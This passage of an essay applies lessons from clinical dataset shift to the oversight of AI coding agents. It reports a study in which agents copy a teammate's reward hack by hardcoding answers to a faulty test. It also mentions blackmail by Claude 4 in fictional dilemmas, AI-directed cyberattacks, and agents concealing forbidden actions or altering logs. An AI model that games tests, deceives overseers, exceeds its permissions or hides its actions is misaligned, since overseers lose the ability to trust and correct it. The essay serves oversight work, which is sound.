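The underlying model had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), so recording its version would not have revealed any of the three. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a similar case. Researchers asked the web version of xAI's Grok 4 to assess a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science, and its average score was 33. Two weeks later the average was 71, with no documented change of version. The version for software developers averaged 25 both times.

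### Agents that copy one another

Most of the letter's 14 questions concern changes outside the model, such as in the patients or a laboratory test. Agents that work together can cause the change themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

The agents solved programming problems, and one of the tests that checked their code was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. Their instructions forbade them to cheat and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if, for example, it wrote code that simply returned the answer the faulty test expected. In many experiments, the agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted or rejected it. These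 are some results for the model that Vaid used most:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the large ones matter because the model was the same throughout. A supplier that tested the agent alone would have measured 7% and missed the problem. A third of the agents that saw the reviewer's rejection still cheated, so catching the cheat wasn't enough either.

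One sentence in the instructions, which told agents how the system accepted code, also had a large effect. Of 68 agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that started with an empty record and no such sentence. A manager might add that sentence without thinking of it as a change to the system.

The finding has clear limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

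The experiments also suggest some remedies. A warning from an honest agent held cheating to 20% when the record didn't mark a cheat as accepted, but 82% cheated despite the same warning when it did. Starting afresh also seemed to help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 39% for fresh agents given only the earlier agent's notes and 32% after an empty record.

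The closest clinical parallel is the model in Bern whose alarms may have prompted some of its own input data.

### What carries over from the clinic

Overseers of any system can learn to name visible changes. For an agent, these include a new version, new tools or a new kind of task.

A reporting route is also worth copying, and the Claude Code episode shows what details the reports need. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. Neither staff use nor internal tests initially reproduced the faults. Three changes had caused them, each affecting different users at a different time, so together they looked like a general decline. Reports that included the date, product version and settings would have made the changes easier to separate. The letter's advice to reply to whoever raised a concern applies here too.

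Version notices would help overseers decide when to check an agent again. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large change in abilities or in which requests the model refuses would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in responses would require updated documentation, and a change to parts such as the standing instructions or safety filters would go into a public log. The proposal resembles the FDA's approach to medical devices, but it has no agreed thresholds yet, and companies could tune their models to the prompts that the monitors use.

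Shared monitoring may work better for advanced AI than in hospitals, because a change to a hosted model often reaches many customers at once. One organisation could test the model daily and warn all of them. The obstacle is partly legal, because six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

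Practice on planted errors is the least developed of these ideas. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues) proposes that an organisation briefly make its AI system worse and see whether staff notice. The organisation first decides what counts as a harmful error and assesses how risky the exercise is. After the drill, it checks for accidental harm, explains the exercise to staff and helps those who missed the error, starting with a simple warning.

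In their example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and one draft in 1,000 contains a planted medical mistake. The software blocks the email if the doctor tries to send it. A doctor who sent 50 such emails a day would see about 11 planted mistakes in a year. If the doctor caught eight, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 43% to 90%. The drill would therefore measure a department's catch rate more precisely than one doctor's.

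Hunter and colleagues report no results, so the drills are still only a proposal. They also warn that staff may become anxious or trust the AI too little after a drill, as some people did in the training experiments. A reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score in a drill that counts only missed errors. Organisations should therefore include good work in the drills and count how much of it reviewers reject.

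For coding agents, a team could run the exercise on a practice copy of its software, which removes most of the risk. The team could plant Vaid's cheats as realistic errors, because the code passes the visible test and looks finished. But the exercise can include only errors that somebody on the team can recognise, so it can't test how reviewers would handle a fault that none of them understands.

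### A checklist for a coding agent

The following list adapts the letter's three groups of causes for someone who oversees a coding agent. It is an untested illustration.

| Group | What may have changed? | What the overseer can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | The model's version, or the company that hosts it | Rerun a fixed set of past tasks |
| Technology | The product's settings or standing instructions | Record the date and compare work from before and after |
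| Technology | The agent's tools and permissions | Approve new access before the agent uses it |
| Technology | The AI judge that reviews the code | Have it grade old work that people have already graded |
| Work and setting | The kind of task, such as a move from small repairs to security | Treat it as a new use and review everything at first |
| Work and setting | The programming language or the code the agent works on | Ask whether anyone has tested the agent on something similar |
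| Work and setting | The tests that check the code | Look closely at any test that the agent fails, edits or reports |
| Behaviour | What the agent can read from other agents | Keep some tests hidden, and mark work as accepted only after it passes them |
| Behaviour | Targets, such as the number of tasks finished | Look for code that passes tests without solving the problem |
| Behaviour | How carefully people review the work | Plant errors in a practice copy and count good work that reviewers reject |

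Some evidence supports the rows on settings, hosting companies, judges and other agents. The others are reasonable guesses from clinical experience. As with the clinical checklist, users would have to set their own priorities. New permissions probably deserve the most attention because a mistake there can do damage straight away.

Hidden tests matter because the figures that managers usually see can improve while the work gets worse. Suppose a team lets its agents read one another's code, and compares 200 tasks from before and after:

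| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the visible tests | 160 | 184 |
| Also passed the hidden tests | 156 | 150 |
| Passed only the visible tests | 4 | 34 |

The success rate on the visible tests rises from 80% to 92%, but the number of programs that pass only the visible tests also rises, from 4 to 34. That is far more than chance would explain, so the overseer should read those programs. The fall from 156 to 150 could easily be chance.

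### Where the comparison fails

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that studying dataset shift trains people to look for change, while an agent's worst faults may be there from the start. Claude 4's blackmail in the fictional dilemmas didn't come from an update that users could have spotted. The Epic sepsis model's main fault also predated the pandemic. An overseer who checks for recent changes and finds none could feel safer than the evidence justifies.

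Agents can also do harm directly. A nurse or doctor can ignore a sepsis alert, but an agent may delete files or send messages before anyone has read its work. Reports and random checks are good for finding frequent, modest errors. If an agent did something seriously harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks, a team that checked 200 random tasks a month would expect to find a case about every four years. Limits on what the agent can do would protect the team from the first day, but the letter gives little advice about them.

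Statistical methods for dataset shift also assume that a model's errors don't depend on who is watching. A pneumonia model that uses the hospital as a clue doesn't hide this. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. If an agent can alter its own logs, a review of those logs may find nothing wrong. Overseers of such agents need records that the agents can't change, a lesson that comes from computer security and accounting rather than dataset shift.
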